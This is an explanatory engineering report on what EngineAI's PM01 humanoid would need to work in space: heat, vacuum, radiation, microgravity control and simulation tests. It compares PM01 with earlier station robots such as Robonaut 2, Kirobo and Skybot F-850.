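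A robot built for use in air relies on it for cooling, though this isn't shown on a specification sheet. Air inside the shell carries heat from the motors to the outer panels. In a vacuum, the gap between the motors and the panels insulates like the wall of a thermos flask. Heat can still travel along metal parts, but bearings, plastic brackets and loose connections slow it down.

Heat already limits the design of humanoids on the ground. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that inflatable covers protect a robot from falls but trap heat, a critical problem for powerful motors. EngineAI's T800 uses active air cooling in its leg joints and can work for up to four hours. EngineAI lists no cooling system for PM01, and the T800's air cooling would not work in a vacuum.

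Engineers could remove this heat by connecting the motors and processors to larger radiating surfaces with copper straps or heat pipes (sealed tubes in which a liquid carries heat by evaporating and condensing). Moving heat across a joint that has to keep turning would be the difficult part. They would have to redesign the inside of the limbs, a much larger change than adding a protective cover.

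The cabin has air, but warm air does not rise in microgravity, so a robot floating in still air would cool poorly. This hardly matters on a short flight, because running at 235 watts for six minutes would warm a 42 kg robot by about 2°C on average. A joint under heavy use would get hotter, and people might touch it. NASA's limit for continuous contact with a surface is 44°C.

### Temperature swings, lubricants and outgassing

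A spacecraft in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and spends up to about 35 minutes of each orbit in shadow. PM01 is heavy enough that its average temperature would change slowly. If it entered shadow at 20°C while using 235 watts, it would cool by roughly 15°C before sunrise.

Thin parts would change temperature much faster. A plastic panel 2 mm thick, facing space with no heat from inside, could fall from 20°C to about −75°C in the same time. Heat from the Earth and the robot would reduce the drop, but the panel would still cool and warm about 16 times a day. Repeated temperature swings can crack plastic, loosen screws and break soldered connections.

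Metals also expand by different amounts. A 10 cm length of aluminium grows by about 0.23 mm when it warms by 100°C, and the same length of steel grows by about 0.12 mm. That difference of about a tenth of a millimetre can be enough to jam or loosen a precise gearbox with steel gears in an aluminium housing. PM01's joints use planetary gears, in which several small gears turn around a central one, so the difference could affect many of the places where gear teeth meet at once.

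Lubricating the gears is another difficulty. Ordinary grease thickens in the cold, so the motors have to work harder to turn the joints. In a vacuum, some of its oil slowly evaporates, leaving the gears drier. Spacecraft builders use greases that evaporate very little, or solid lubricants such as molybdenum disulphide. EngineAI does not specify PM01's grease, but it has no reason to use an expensive space grease in a robot for schools and shops.

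Plastics, glue, rubber and cable insulation also give off vapour in a vacuum, a process called outgassing. The vapour can condense on cold surfaces and cloud a camera lens, or settle on a station's windows and solar panels. Engineers commonly test for this by heating a sample to 125°C in a vacuum for 24 hours, then measuring how much mass it loses and how much of the vapour condenses nearby. Engineers would have to test or replace PM01's materials, because a station operator would want to protect its own equipment as well as the robot.

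All of these changes can be made with existing technology, but a PM01 with new grease, cables, coatings, heaters and heat paths would have much less in common with the 88,000-yuan model and would cost far more. Radiation may require changes to the electronics as well.

### Moving without a floor

When PM01 raises an arm on Earth, its feet press against the floor and keep its body still. In microgravity it floats freely, so raising an arm also turns its body.

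This follows from the conservation of angular momentum. For a body turning about one axis, angular momentum is the speed of rotation multiplied by the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the body is to turn. The robot's total angular momentum cannot change unless something outside the robot pushes or pulls on it. If the robot starts at rest, that total is zero, so when its arm turns one way, the rest of it has to turn the other way.

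In a simple model with one axis, let L be the moment of inertia of the limb and B that of the rest of the body. If the limb swings through an angle θ relative to the body, the body turns in the opposite direction by:

θ × L ÷ (B + L)

EngineAI does not publish the masses of PM01's parts. Assume 3 kg for each arm, 8 kg for each leg and 20 kg for the torso and head. Treat an arm as a straight rod 0.55 m long and a leg as a rod 0.7 m long. For a swing of 90 degrees, the results are:

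| Moving limb | Moment of inertia of the limb | Moment of inertia of the rest | Turn of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0.30 kg·m² | 5.0 kg·m² | About 5 degrees |
| Leg | 1.3 kg·m² | 3.5 kg·m² | About 24 degrees |

The body turns just as far whether the arm takes one second or one minute to move, because speed does not appear in the formula.

The model places the joint at the body's centre of mass. This is nearly true for the hip, but the shoulder is much higher. A calculation that includes the shoulder's height gives about 2 degrees when a hanging arm swings forward to the horizontal, and about 7 degrees when it continues to straight overhead. The model's answer of 5 degrees is therefore about right for an average arm movement.

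A five-degree turn of the robot's body would leave a hand 70 cm from its centre about 6 cm from where the controller meant to put it, far enough to miss a bolt during a repair. The error is predictable, so a robot with accurate data on its masses and a good measurement of its own rotation can plan for the turn or correct it while moving.

A weightless robot can turn to face a new direction without touching anything, much as a falling cat rights itself. If it swings a straight arm forward and brings it back folded, its body turns in reaction each time, but the two turns do not cancel, so repeating the movement changes the direction the robot faces. PM01's waist, which can turn through more than 300 degrees, would be well suited to such movements.

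Touching things causes larger problems. If PM01 had a hand and used a spanner on a stiff bolt while floating freely, ten newton-metres of torque for one second would leave the robot spinning at about 115 degrees per second, or a full turn roughly every three seconds. A push of 20 newtons for half a second would send it drifting backwards at 24 cm per second.

Astronauts brace themselves by holding a rail or fixing their feet in a restraint. PM01 has flat feet for walking and no hands, so it would need an attachment to the station before it could use its strength. Once attached, it would no longer float freely, and many of its movements would be much easier to control. But its legs would be largely useless unless they could grip.

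### Why a walking controller does not carry over

EngineAI trains PM01's movements in simulation, where the robot can practise for thousands of hours without physically falling over in a laboratory. The software uses recordings of human movement and adversarial learning, in which one program scores how closely another's movements resemble the recordings.

Other researchers use the same approach. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) describes giving random commands to a program that had learned a wide range of movements. Simulated versions of PM01 and Unitree's G1 performed varied movements without becoming unstable, and pairs of simulated robots fought each other. This is good evidence that a learned controller can handle PM01's joints, but not that it can do so in weightlessness, because fighting on two feet depends on gravity and a floor.

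Almost everything a walking controller learns depends on gravity, including how hard the feet press on the floor, how quickly the body falls when it tilts and where to step to stop the fall. In microgravity the feet do not press on the floor and the body does not fall, but the controller would still make corrections for falling.

PM01's sensors would also mislead its controller. A robot standing still can find "down" with an accelerometer, which measures the floor's upward push. In free fall the accelerometer reads almost zero, whatever the robot's orientation. If the controller classified this reading as a fall, it might kick out a leg to recover. By the estimate above, a 90-degree kick would turn the body by 24 degrees, and the controller might respond to that turn with another kick.

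Engineers could adapt EngineAI's open training code to produce a controller for microgravity, but they would need to change the training goals. Rewarding a controller for staying upright and walking forward would teach it little of use there. A better goal would be to hold one rail, reach for the next and let go of the first only when the second grip is secure. PM01 would need hands to do this outside the simulator.

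The radio link is another weakness. EngineAI warns that a robot more than 30 m from its handheld controller may lose the connection and tip over. If PM01 worked outside a space station, its operator would probably be inside, behind a metal hull that blocks much of the signal. PM01 would need a different link, and software that kept the robot holding on to the station if the link failed.

### What a seat in the cabin changes

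Most of the obstacles to working outside the spacecraft do not apply if PM01 only sits in the cabin. In the table, PM01 is assumed to be switched off and to stay in its seat.

| Condition | Work outside | Seat in the cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Grease, plastics and battery have to withstand it | None, unless the cabin leaks |
| Heat | Hot joints and processors, cold outer parts | No heat from the robot |
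| Floating body | Every movement turns the robot | Seat holds the robot still |
| Hands | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Control software | Needs new training | Unnecessary |
| Battery | Large, with a difficult safety case | Can stay on the ground |
| Launch and landing | Survives them as cargo | Survives them in a seat |

PM01 should be able to withstand a cushioned landing. Wang and colleagues, whose team included EngineAI staff, dropped humanoid joints onto concrete from a height of 1 m, and the unprotected joints failed after around twenty drops. A seat and harness should be much gentler than concrete. Launch vibration is a separate risk because it can loosen connectors and screws that survive a single blow.

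Switching the robot on would bring back some of the difficulties. EngineAI tells customers to keep people at least 5 m away when its robots are standing, walking or running, which would be impossible in a six-seat cabin. It makes an exception for handshakes and similar demonstrations, as long as people understand the risks, the robot moves slowly and an operator is ready to stop it.

On the ground, PM01's emergency stop cuts the power and the robot falls. In microgravity, a drifting robot would keep drifting with its joints loose. At 2 m per second, its top speed on the ground, the 42 kg robot would have as much energy as if it had fallen 20 cm. A collision could injure a passenger, so PM01 would need a tether if it left its seat.

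Even without power, PM01 could be a hazard during the flight, because its joints would be free to move. If the capsule decelerated at four times normal gravity, an 8 kg leg would press on its supports like a 32 kg weight. InterstellOr would need to strap down PM01's arms and legs as well as its body, so its limbs couldn't swing into the person in the next seat.

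## Laboratory and simulation tests of similar hardware and control

A search up to early December 2026 found no test of PM01 in a vacuum, in microgravity, under radiation or at orbital temperatures. On 1 February, Internet Info Agency wrote that the robot "will now face its first test" in such conditions, but the search found no result. Researchers have tested PM01 on Earth and have tried related computers and control methods in conditions closer to those of space.

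### Tests of PM01 on the ground

*Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a program that learned badminton strokes in simulation and then ran on a real PM01 without further training. The robot lunged, turned its trunk and hit the shuttlecock at a suitable angle, but its movements differed from those in the simulation.

This is good evidence that a simulated PM01 resembles the real one closely enough for skills to transfer on Earth. But the robot's technique depended on the floor, because the program turned the torso and moved the whole body into position to make up for the arms having only five joints each.

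The other experiment tested how well PM01 survives a fall. The joints that Wang and colleagues dropped onto concrete lasted about twenty drops, but the complete robot had cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed or broken motors after only one or two hard falls, such as a sideways slip. With pads of a soft material that stiffens on impact, it survived more than thirty falls in a row. EngineAI's founder, Zhao Tongyang, co-wrote the paper, and the company had little reason to exaggerate how easily its unpadded robot breaks.

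The damaged circuit boards suggest that launch vibration could be a risk. The pads could also protect passengers. In a test where PM01's arm hit a punching bag, the pads cut peak pressure by 59%. The team did not test them in a vacuum or in extreme cold, and warned that temperature could affect their performance.

The pressure measurements also imply that PM01 has a surface area of about 1.1 square metres, less than the 1.5 assumed in the earlier heat calculation. With less area to radiate from, a robot using 235 watts in shadow would settle at about −19°C instead of −38°C.

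Unitree's G1, a humanoid of similar size, walked more than 130,000 steps at −47.4°C in Xinjiang, according to Ngo (2026) in *China’s humanoid robot becomes first in the world to take 130,000 steps*. This is encouraging for the motors and battery of a commercial humanoid, but the G1 wore a padded jacket and plastic sleeves to keep warm. It also had air around it to cool hot parts, and did not have to warm up and cool down 16 times a day as it would in orbit.

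### How radiation damages electronics

Space radiation consists mostly of fast charged particles, which damage electronics in two ways. The first is gradual and begins when radiation knocks electrons loose in the thin insulating layers inside a transistor, leaving positive charge trapped there. As this charge builds up, the transistor starts to switch at the wrong voltage or leak current when it should be off. Engineers measure the exposure as total ionising dose, in rads. One rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram of material, and a krad is 1,000 rads.

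The other kind of damage, a single-event effect, comes from one particle. As the particle crosses a chip, it leaves a trail of charge that can change a stored 0 to a 1 or freeze the processor. In the worst case, the charge opens a path for a large current, which can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. A single-event effect can happen in the first minute of a mission or not at all, so engineers estimate how often to expect one.

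### Beam tests of the Jetson Orin

The education edition of PM01 carries an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for running AI programs. *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* describes tests of the AGX Orin, a larger module in the same family, using a proton beam to look for single-event effects and radioactive cobalt-60 to build up a total dose. Initial results suggest that the AGX Orin works only up to about 19 krad.

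The table compares this limit with three exposures. The figure for the space station comes from a common rule of thumb of about 600 rads in ten years. The figure for the CYZ1 flight is an estimate that applies the station's dose rate to the whole flight.

| Exposure | Total dose | Share of the 19 krad limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20-minute suborbital flight | About 0.002 rads | About one eight-millionth |
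| One year on the space station | About 60 rads | About 0.3% |
| One year in a low orbit near the poles, behind 4 mm of aluminium | Less than 1,000 rads | Up to about 5% |

The actual dose on CYZ1 would probably be lower still, because the capsule would stay below the Earth's radiation belts, while the station regularly crosses the edge of one over the South Atlantic. Outside a station, PM01's dose would be higher than the table's figures if its thin shell were the only shielding. Even so, total dose is unlikely to stop an Orin module in its first year in low orbit.

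Single-event effects are a more serious concern. Engineers often screen hardware for the space station with 10 billion high-energy protons per square centimetre, which reveals most faults likely to occur at least once in ten years. If faults occurred at the same rate as in orbit, a once-in-ten-years fault would have about a 1 in 260,000 chance of occurring during a 20-minute flight. A computer that froze once a month in orbit would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of freezing during the flight.

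If PM01's computer froze on a short flight with the robot strapped down, it would hardly matter, since someone could restart it afterwards. Outside a station, the computer might freeze just as PM01 let go of one rail to reach for another. The hand still holding on would then have to stay closed without instructions from the computer.

The AGX results are only a rough guide to PM01 because the Orin NX has its own memory and voltage regulators. The researchers expected such parts to be more sensitive than the main chip, so they tested a whole module. Other researchers have tested the Orin NX itself in a proton beam. The G-RADNEXT Workshop's *Session Program* (2025) lists a talk by Lembit Sihver, of the company Cosmic Shielding, on testing an Orin chip behind shielding with protons and heavier particles.

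A fault in PM01's main processor, battery electronics or motor drive circuits could also stop the robot, even if the Orin kept working. The search found no beam tests of these parts.

### A controller for climbing in microgravity

A robot working outside a station would have to move without drifting away. In *Gait-Level Motion Design and Evaluation Framework for Grasp-Based Dynamic Locomotion in Microgravity*, Moon, Kim and Yim (2026) simulated four-limbed robots that pull themselves from one anchor point to the next. They took the body and upper limbs from Unitree's B2, a commercial four-legged robot, and added ankles and grippers.

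A robot keeps its hold as long as its grips can withstand every force and twist acting on it. The researchers write this condition as:

W(motion) + W(others) ∈ W(feasible)

Each W stands for wrenches, an engineering term for a force combined with a twist. W(motion) comes from the robot's own movement, and W(others) from outside causes such as a collision or a shifting load. W(feasible) is the set of all wrenches that the current grips can resist, and ∈ means that the total must lie within this set, or a grip fails.

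The controller works in five steps:

1. It receives the positions of the robot and the anchors, as if cameras had already found them.
2. It chooses the next anchor for each limb, normally about 20 cm further on.
3. It compares the orders in which the limbs could let go. For each order, it calculates how much force and twist the remaining grips could resist, and favours the order whose weakest moment is strongest.
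4. It plans smooth paths for the body and the moving limbs, then converts them into joint angles.
5. It calculates the torque for each motor from the robot's masses and planned movement, and corrects any errors in position or speed. On Earth it would also need torque to hold up the robot's weight.

The team tested seven ways of moving on each of two robot designs, running every combination over 100 random courses 5 m long. Only 11 of the 1,400 runs failed, all because the robot could not reach a required position within the limits of its joints. Six occurred when the robot kept its body low and four when it took long strides. With the standard settings, a crossing took about 103 seconds, a speed of roughly 5 cm per second.

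This success rate of over 99% shows that the planning works when the robot knows exactly where everything is. Finding a handrail in glaring sunlight could be much harder. Each simulated gripper was also idealised as a ball that stuck to an anchor with a pull of up to 130 newtons, so the robot never had to close fingers around a rail.

The simulated robots had four gripping limbs with six joints each. PM01 could grip only with its two arms, which have five joints each and would need hands, because its feet cannot grip. Moon and colleagues kept the periods with only two grips short because two of their simulated grips could not resist a twist in every direction. PM01 would have only one grip each time it moved a hand, so the other hand would have to clamp the rail firmly enough to stop the body from twisting.

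The forces could be small if PM01 moved slowly. Stopping a 42 kg robot from 5 cm per second in half a second takes about 4 newtons of force, less than the weight of half a litre of water. The robot's motors are strong enough for this kind of climbing, so the hands and the control software are the main obstacles.

*Graph-search planning and dual-target Cartesian control for cross-plane dual-arm climbing* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot astronaut that climbs with two arms and is closer to PM01's shape. The program first finds the shortest route across a grid of fixtures that the robot's hands can attach to. For each move, the robot pulls one hand out of its fixture, swings its body and arm together, and inserts the hand into the next. The controller guides the body and the moving hand at the same time because each affects the other.

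The simulated robot could climb from one surface to another in surroundings like a space station module. Purpose-built fixtures make a secure grip much easier, but a station operator would have to install them along the route. Relying on them would weaken the main argument for a humanoid, which is that it can use the existing handrails.

The robot also has to steady itself before it can do precise work. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Attitude Stabilization Control for Robot Astronauts* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a simulated robot with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The robot learned to reduce its drift and rotation from a range of starting conditions. PM01 would need this kind of new training, but the team did not test it on a real robot.

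### AI control on Earth and the capture of floating objects

AI now controls humanoids on Earth well enough for companies to try them in factories. Some robots can also find their own way outdoors. Ngo, citing the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, reported that the G1 in Xinjiang walked fully autonomously, using satellite positioning accurate to within centimetres.

Some abilities of such AI should carry over to space, because recognising a tool, understanding an instruction and putting the steps of a job in order do not depend on gravity. Physical skills carry over much less well, even for a fixed-base arm, which does not have to balance.

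In *AstroBench* (2026), Wang, Deng and colleagues simulated such an arm trying to catch loose objects inside a spacecraft. They controlled it with π0.5, a general-purpose AI model for robots, without training the model for weightlessness. The arm caught 2 of 200 objects that started at rest and 4 of 200 that were already moving. A simpler program trained specifically to catch a cube succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with a still cube and 6 of 10 with a moving one.

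A floating object drifts away if one finger touches it before the others, whereas on Earth a table holds it in place while the fingers close. Timing is also harder because the object keeps moving while the model works out what to do. *Contact Is Not Capture* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-6 Astra, another general-purpose AI model. The model failed in all 100 attempts, taking so long to respond that objects floated out of reach.

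The same team built a controller called Astro 0 to deal with both problems. A large AI model generates a series of arm movements from camera images, but the images are out of date by the time the arm moves. A small, fast network therefore revises the next two commands every 80 milliseconds, based on the arm's current position, the age of the image, the time left and how often the gripper has closed. During training, this network received a reward only if the arm held the object steadily for the entire final second.

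In 1,800 trials with moving objects, Astro 0 touched the object in 97.7% and was holding it securely at the end in 87.8%. Most of the objects that got away did so after the arm had touched them. Success stayed between about 84% and 89% across changes in the objects' friction, bounce and mass.

The improvement over π0.5 without special training is large enough to show that training for weightlessness matters. The exact percentages are less reliable because Astroup Lab, the Beijing company that led the work, designed both the test and the controller that did best in it. The objects also moved slowly, at no more than 5 cm per second. Most importantly, the arm was fixed to the cabin, whereas PM01 would have to catch an object while its own body was turning.

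A robot that can steer itself in the air has an easier task than PM01, which has no fans or thrusters. *mjorbit* (2026) describes a simulation in which NASA's Astrobee, a cube-shaped flying robot, had to stop its own spin, fly to a drifting 5 kg module and hold it by a handle. Astrobee succeeded in 88% of 1,024 trials. If PM01 missed its target and had nothing within reach, it could not turn back.

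Developers have few demonstrations from space for training a general-purpose model, and results from one robot may not suit another with a different body. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (2026), a review, notes that no large control models trained on a wide range of space manipulation tasks have yet appeared. Computing power and electricity are also limited, which is a particular difficulty for PM01 because its Orin module has only 16 GB of memory. A larger model could run on another computer in the station and send PM01 instructions, but the robot would still need its own fast controller in case the connection failed.

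Retraining a humanoid can work when gravity is weaker than Earth's. In *Training Humanoid Robots to Walk in Lunar Gravity Using Reinforcement learning*, Klein and Roberts (2025) trained a simulated Unitree G1 to walk on the Moon, and it learned to take shorter steps and push off mainly with its toes. The Moon's gravity still pulls the robot's feet to the ground, but PM01 would not have that pull outside a space station and would have to learn to move by gripping.

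### Imitating weightlessness with real robots

Before sending a robot to space, engineers can test it in several partial imitations of weightlessness. An air-bearing platform rides on a thin film of air over a very flat floor, so the robot can slide and turn with almost no friction. If the robot moves an arm, its body turns in response, much as it would in space. The main drawback is that the platform cannot rise, fall or tip over. *PINGU* (2026) describes such a platform, which has two arms and force sensors in both wrists and is well suited to testing how a floating robot makes contact with another object.

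Another method is to mount the robot on industrial arms that move it the way a computer calculates it would move in space. This allows movement in every direction, but the robot is not floating, so any error in the calculation affects the test.

*Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a floating-platform test of a legged robot that pushed itself back and forth between two walls. After each push, a learned controller had to turn the robot 180 degrees so its feet would meet the opposite wall. The robot completed at least five cycles in separate tests of each direction of rotation. This shows that a real legged robot can control its rotation without standing on anything, but the researchers had programmed the push in advance.

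Aircraft offer true free fall for a short time. According to TUM's *Collaborative robot algorithms in weightlessness evaluated*, each dive-like arc of an Airbus A310 gives about 22 seconds of near-weightlessness. Just before and after, everything on board is effectively 1.8 times as heavy as normal. The university's team used such flights to compare how its robot control programs behaved with and without gravity.

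The weightlessness is imperfect, with accelerations of up to 2% of normal gravity. If that acceleration stayed constant in one direction, a floating robot would drift about 10 cm in one second and 40 cm in two. Engineers have to separate this drift from the effects of the robot's own movements.

PM01 could fly on a research aircraft long before 2028. These aircraft usually fly about 30 arcs in one trip, for a total of about 11 minutes of microgravity, compared with three to six minutes on CYZ1. CYZ1's microgravity would be continuous, which would help with a slow movement that takes several minutes. For most early tests of an arm or a grip, an aircraft would be more useful, because engineers could change the software between arcs and try again.

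A team at ETH Zurich combined these methods for SpaceHopper, a three-legged robot. *SpaceHopper* (2024) describes training the robot in simulation to turn itself upright, then testing it in a frame that supported its weight and let its body rotate. The frame changed the robot's movement considerably, so the team treated the test mainly as a check on the mechanics, electronics and software. SpaceHopper later manoeuvred in free fall on an aircraft, according to Popular Science's *Watch a tripod robot test its asteroid leaping skills*.

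### The sequence of tests and PM01's place in it

In a review published in *Applied Sciences* in May 2026, Fang and colleagues group humanoid robot astronauts by mission into those that help people inside a spacecraft, those that work outside it or service satellites, and those that explore the surface of a moon or planet. EngineAI's announcement covers jobs from all these groups, although they need different robots. For example, a robot helping inside a station doesn't need protection from vacuum, and a robot on the Moon needs legs that can walk.

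The review concludes that robot astronauts are "not simple extensions of terrestrial humanoids". It argues that engineers have to design the mission and the robot's body, way of making contact, senses and autonomy together, because they all affect one another. This judgement is based on a survey of the field by researchers who develop specialised space robots themselves, but the experiments on catching floating objects support it.

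The conclusion applies less strongly to individual parts. Moon and colleagues started from a commercial robot's body, and the beam test suggests that a commercial computer can tolerate the total radiation dose from a year in low orbit. EngineAI could therefore reuse some of PM01's parts, even if it had to replace most of the software and redesign the limbs.

Fang and colleagues set three priorities for future work. Robots need to control their whole bodies as they gain and lose contact with their surroundings. They also need to work under supervised autonomy, carrying out steps by themselves while a person sets goals and can take over. Such a system has to cope with communication delays and make clear to everyone whether the person or the robot is in control. Finally, researchers need standard tests that connect simulation with each later stage, up to a demonstration in a real mission.

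The table gives an example of each stage. In the example from a real mission, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues used a learned program to control an Astrobee aboard the station in May 2025 (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, 2025).

| Stage | Example with another robot | PM01 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Climbing between anchors (Moon and colleagues) | EngineAI mentions "scenario simulations" but gives no results |
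| Imitation of weightlessness on the ground | Turning between two walls on a floating platform | No test found |
| Short period of microgravity | Control programs on an aircraft (TUM) | Possible on CYZ1, if the robot is switched on |
| Trials with a person in control for part of the task | Handover between human guidance and automation (TUM) | No test found for space work |
| Demonstration in a real mission | Learned control of an Astrobee (Chapin and colleagues) | None announced |

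On the public evidence, PM01 is still at the simulation stage. The badminton experiment shows that its software can move from simulation to a real robot, but only on Earth. A flight on CYZ1 with the robot switched on would take PM01 straight to the microgravity stage. Without ground tests for comparison, engineers would struggle to tell whether an unexpected movement came from the software, a loose joint or the motion of the capsule. If the robot flew switched off, the flight could show whether its parts survive launch and landing, but would not test its control.

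According to The Robot Report, the startup Icarus Robotics plans to test its free-flying Joy robot on the International Space Station in 2027. Voyager Technologies, a US company unrelated to InterstellOr, has agreed to handle Joy's safety certification, launch arrangements and support during the mission. EngineAI has not announced an equivalent agreement for PM01 to work on any space station.

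## What earlier robots did in space

At least three humanoid robots have been aboard the International Space Station: NASA's Robonaut 2, Japan's Kirobo and Russia's Skybot F-850. India hopes to launch another humanoid robot, Vyommitra, around the end of 2026.

| | Robonaut 2 | Kirobo | Skybot F-850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the station | 2011 to 2018 | 2013 to 2015 | 11 days in 2019 |
| Size | About 1 m from waist to head and 150 kg, before NASA added legs | 34 cm, 1 kg | About 1.8 m, 106 kg |
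| Control | Ground controllers, or an astronaut in virtual reality gear | Speech | Mostly a person whose movements it copied |
| Work | Switches, tools, cleaning, airflow readings | Conversation | Trials with tools and connectors |
| Fate | Museum | Returned to Earth | Retired after one flight |

### Robonaut 2 on a fixed stand

NASA and General Motors began work on Robonaut 2, or R2, in 2007. *Robonaut's Return to ISS* (Rogers, 2019) describes a rushed five-month effort to turn a laboratory robot into one that could fly in space. This is a hopeful precedent for PM01, although R2 only had to work inside the International Space Station and NASA had been developing such robots since 1998.

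R2 launched on the space shuttle *Discovery* on 24 February 2011. Controllers first powered it up in August and first moved it in October. At that stage it was only a head and torso with two arms and hands. Each arm had seven degrees of freedom and each hand had 12, according to *Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station* by Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues. PM01's arms have five degrees of freedom each, and it has no hands.

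NASA fixed R2 to a stand and powered it through a cable, so it did not float or need a battery. R2 did most of its work at a board of switches, knobs, valves and connectors like those on the station. Ground controllers ran prepared sequences of movements, and R2 used its cameras to check whether a switch had moved. If the switch had not moved, R2 tried again with a slightly different movement.

An astronaut could also control R2 by wearing a vest, gloves and a virtual reality helmet. The robot copied the astronaut's movements and caught a floating object this way. The AI-controlled arms that failed at similar catches in simulation had no person to judge the timing.

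R2's most useful job was measuring the airflow from the station's vents so engineers would know when to change the filters. Astronauts found this tedious because they had to hold the meter very still and read out numbers that kept changing. R2 could hold it steady and send the readings to the ground through its cameras. R2 had done the job twice when Ahlstrom and colleagues wrote their paper, more than a year into the experiments.

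Safety checks slowed the work. R2 detected collisions in two independent ways, with force sensors in its shoulders and torque sensors in its joints. The safety software ran on computers in its chest, so it would still work if the link to the controllers failed. But Rogers reports that the system often stopped the robot when nothing was wrong, and the team needed a safety panel's approval to change the system's limits. NASA considered this caution right for the first uncaged robot inside a spacecraft. A station operator would probably be just as careful with PM01.

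Smithsonian magazine's *A Robot Just Might Be an Astronaut's Best Friend* (2025) concludes that R2 performed well inside the station but never went on a spacewalk. That is a fair summary of the tests, but pressing buttons on a practice board saved astronauts no time, and the published record contains few jobs that saved any.

### R2's climbing legs

NASA sent R2 a pair of legs in April 2014. Each was about 1.2 m long, with seven joints and a clamp instead of a foot. The clamp could grip a handrail or lock into the mounting tracks on the station's walls, and it had cameras to help locate both.

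Once closed, R2's clamp stayed locked even when its motor had no power, so the robot would keep its hold if its computer froze during a climb. PM01 would need something similar on its hands or feet.

The handrails and tracks inside the station can take only limited force. Ahlstrom and colleagues describe software that continually calculated the robot's momentum and would stop the motors if the momentum rose too high. A sensor in each leg measured the load separately. The legs had no brakes, so that astronauts could push R2 aside if it blocked a hatch during an emergency. Astronauts could also shut R2 down by deliberately bumping it.

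NASA designed the legs for eventual use outside the station, with suitable materials and electronics that had passed radiation tests. The torso still needed replacing before R2 could go outside, because it relied on fans for cooling.

R2 was also due to receive a 5.8 kilowatt-hour lithium-ion battery, enough for an average spacewalk and about 12 times the estimated capacity of PM01's battery. The design had at least three safeguards against each hazard. NASA delayed and later cancelled the battery, so R2 never worked on the station without a cable.

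### The power fault and R2's return

The new legs required faster computers, which exposed an electrical fault that had been in R2 from the start. R2 lacked the proper wire to return current from its computers to the power supply, so the current returned through a thinner path that engineers had not intended for it. That path could carry the current for the old processors but not for the new ones, and a connector in R2's backpack overheated and failed.

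Accounts differ on how soon the trouble began. Rogers writes that the first checks after the upgrade succeeded, with healthy sensors and working communications, and that the processors stopped responding later, during a software update. *NASA's Ailing Robonaut 2 Will Return from Space for Long-Overdue Repairs*, citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that data was missing the day after the upgrade and that the legs did not move when the motors first had power. In both accounts, the robot got steadily worse.

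Six astronauts spent ten sessions trying to find the fault. Their attempts caused further damage, as R2's project manager, Julia Badger, explained in collectSPACE's *Robonaut returns to Earth for repairs after 7 years on space station* (2018). Engineers eventually proposed sending up a cable to bypass the damaged wiring, but the station's managers decided to bring R2 back to Earth, where it landed in May 2018.

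Back on Earth, engineers repaired the fault and found three more places where current might take an unintended path. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA's Robonaut to Return to Space Station With Legs Attached* described the robot in 2019 as nearly ready to fly again. NASA planned five sessions to check it on the station, which would have taken an American astronaut 11 hours and 10 minutes in total. The robot was meant to save astronauts time, so on its second stay it would first have had to make up for the time spent on these checks.

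R2 never returned to space. Other cargo, including a new toilet, took priority, according to a curator interviewed for *NASA's Robonaut-2 reunited with its ride into space at Smithsonian* (Pearlman, 2024). The robot went on display near Washington in October 2024.

This history weakens the argument that a cheap robot would be easy to replace. A spare R2 of the same design would probably have had the same missing wire. Even after NASA repaired the original, the robot could not get a place on a cargo ship. PM01's low price would still help with tests on the ground, but it would not make cargo space or astronauts' time less valuable. PM01's smaller size would help a little with cargo space.

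### Kirobo's conversations

Kirobo was a talking robot small enough to stand on a table. Toyota, the University of Tokyo, the advertising firm Dentsu and the robot designer Tomotaka Takahashi developed it to keep the Japanese astronaut Koichi Wakata company. Kirobo reached the station on an uncrewed cargo ship in August 2013, before Wakata arrived, and returned to Earth in February 2015.

Kirobo's task was to hold conversations, only in Japanese. It had a head, arms and legs, but its task required no physical work. It succeeded at this modest goal, which suited it, and its human shape probably made it more appealing to talk to.

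PM01 could do something similar during a flight on CYZ1, such as speaking to passengers from its seat. This would be good publicity and much safer than letting a 42 kg robot move around the cabin. But it would show little about whether PM01 could repair anything.

### Skybot F-850's eleven days on the station

Skybot F-850 is the closest precedent for PM01's seat on CYZ1. It was the space version of FEDOR, a Russian humanoid originally built for rescue work, and it could walk on Earth. Russia launched it on 22 August 2019 in the commander's seat of a Soyuz capsule that carried no people.

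The robot docked with the station on 27 August and left on 6 September. Cosmonauts tested it with tools and, according to International Business Times' *Russia’s Humanoid Robot Returns From The International Space Station*, with connectors. A video showed it holding a drill shakily until the cosmonaut Alexei Ovchinin took the drill away. AFP's *Russia terminates robot Fedor after space odyssey* (2019) reported that Ovchinin also complained that it had taken more than a dozen attempts to switch the robot on.

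Officials at the company that built Skybot gave very different verdicts. In TASS's *Nearly all experiments involving Russia’s Fedor robot were completed*, the company's chief scientist, Igor Sokhin, called the experiment "almost 100% complete" and said fears about handling the robot in weightlessness had proved untrue. The following Wednesday, the company's executive director, Yevgeny Dudorov, said Skybot could not replace astronauts on spacewalks and would not fly again.

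Both statements can be true, because Skybot could complete nearly every planned test and still be unsuitable for the work Russia wanted it to do. PM01 could also meet a modest goal, such as sitting still through a flight and returning undamaged, and still be unsuitable for work in space.

Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, acknowledged the design's limits, saying that the robot's legs had been immobilised for the trip and that it had no program for moving along the station by gripping handrails. The agency's head at the time, Dmitry Rogozin, said that the next robot would look less human. Dudorov said that long legs were not needed on a spacewalk.

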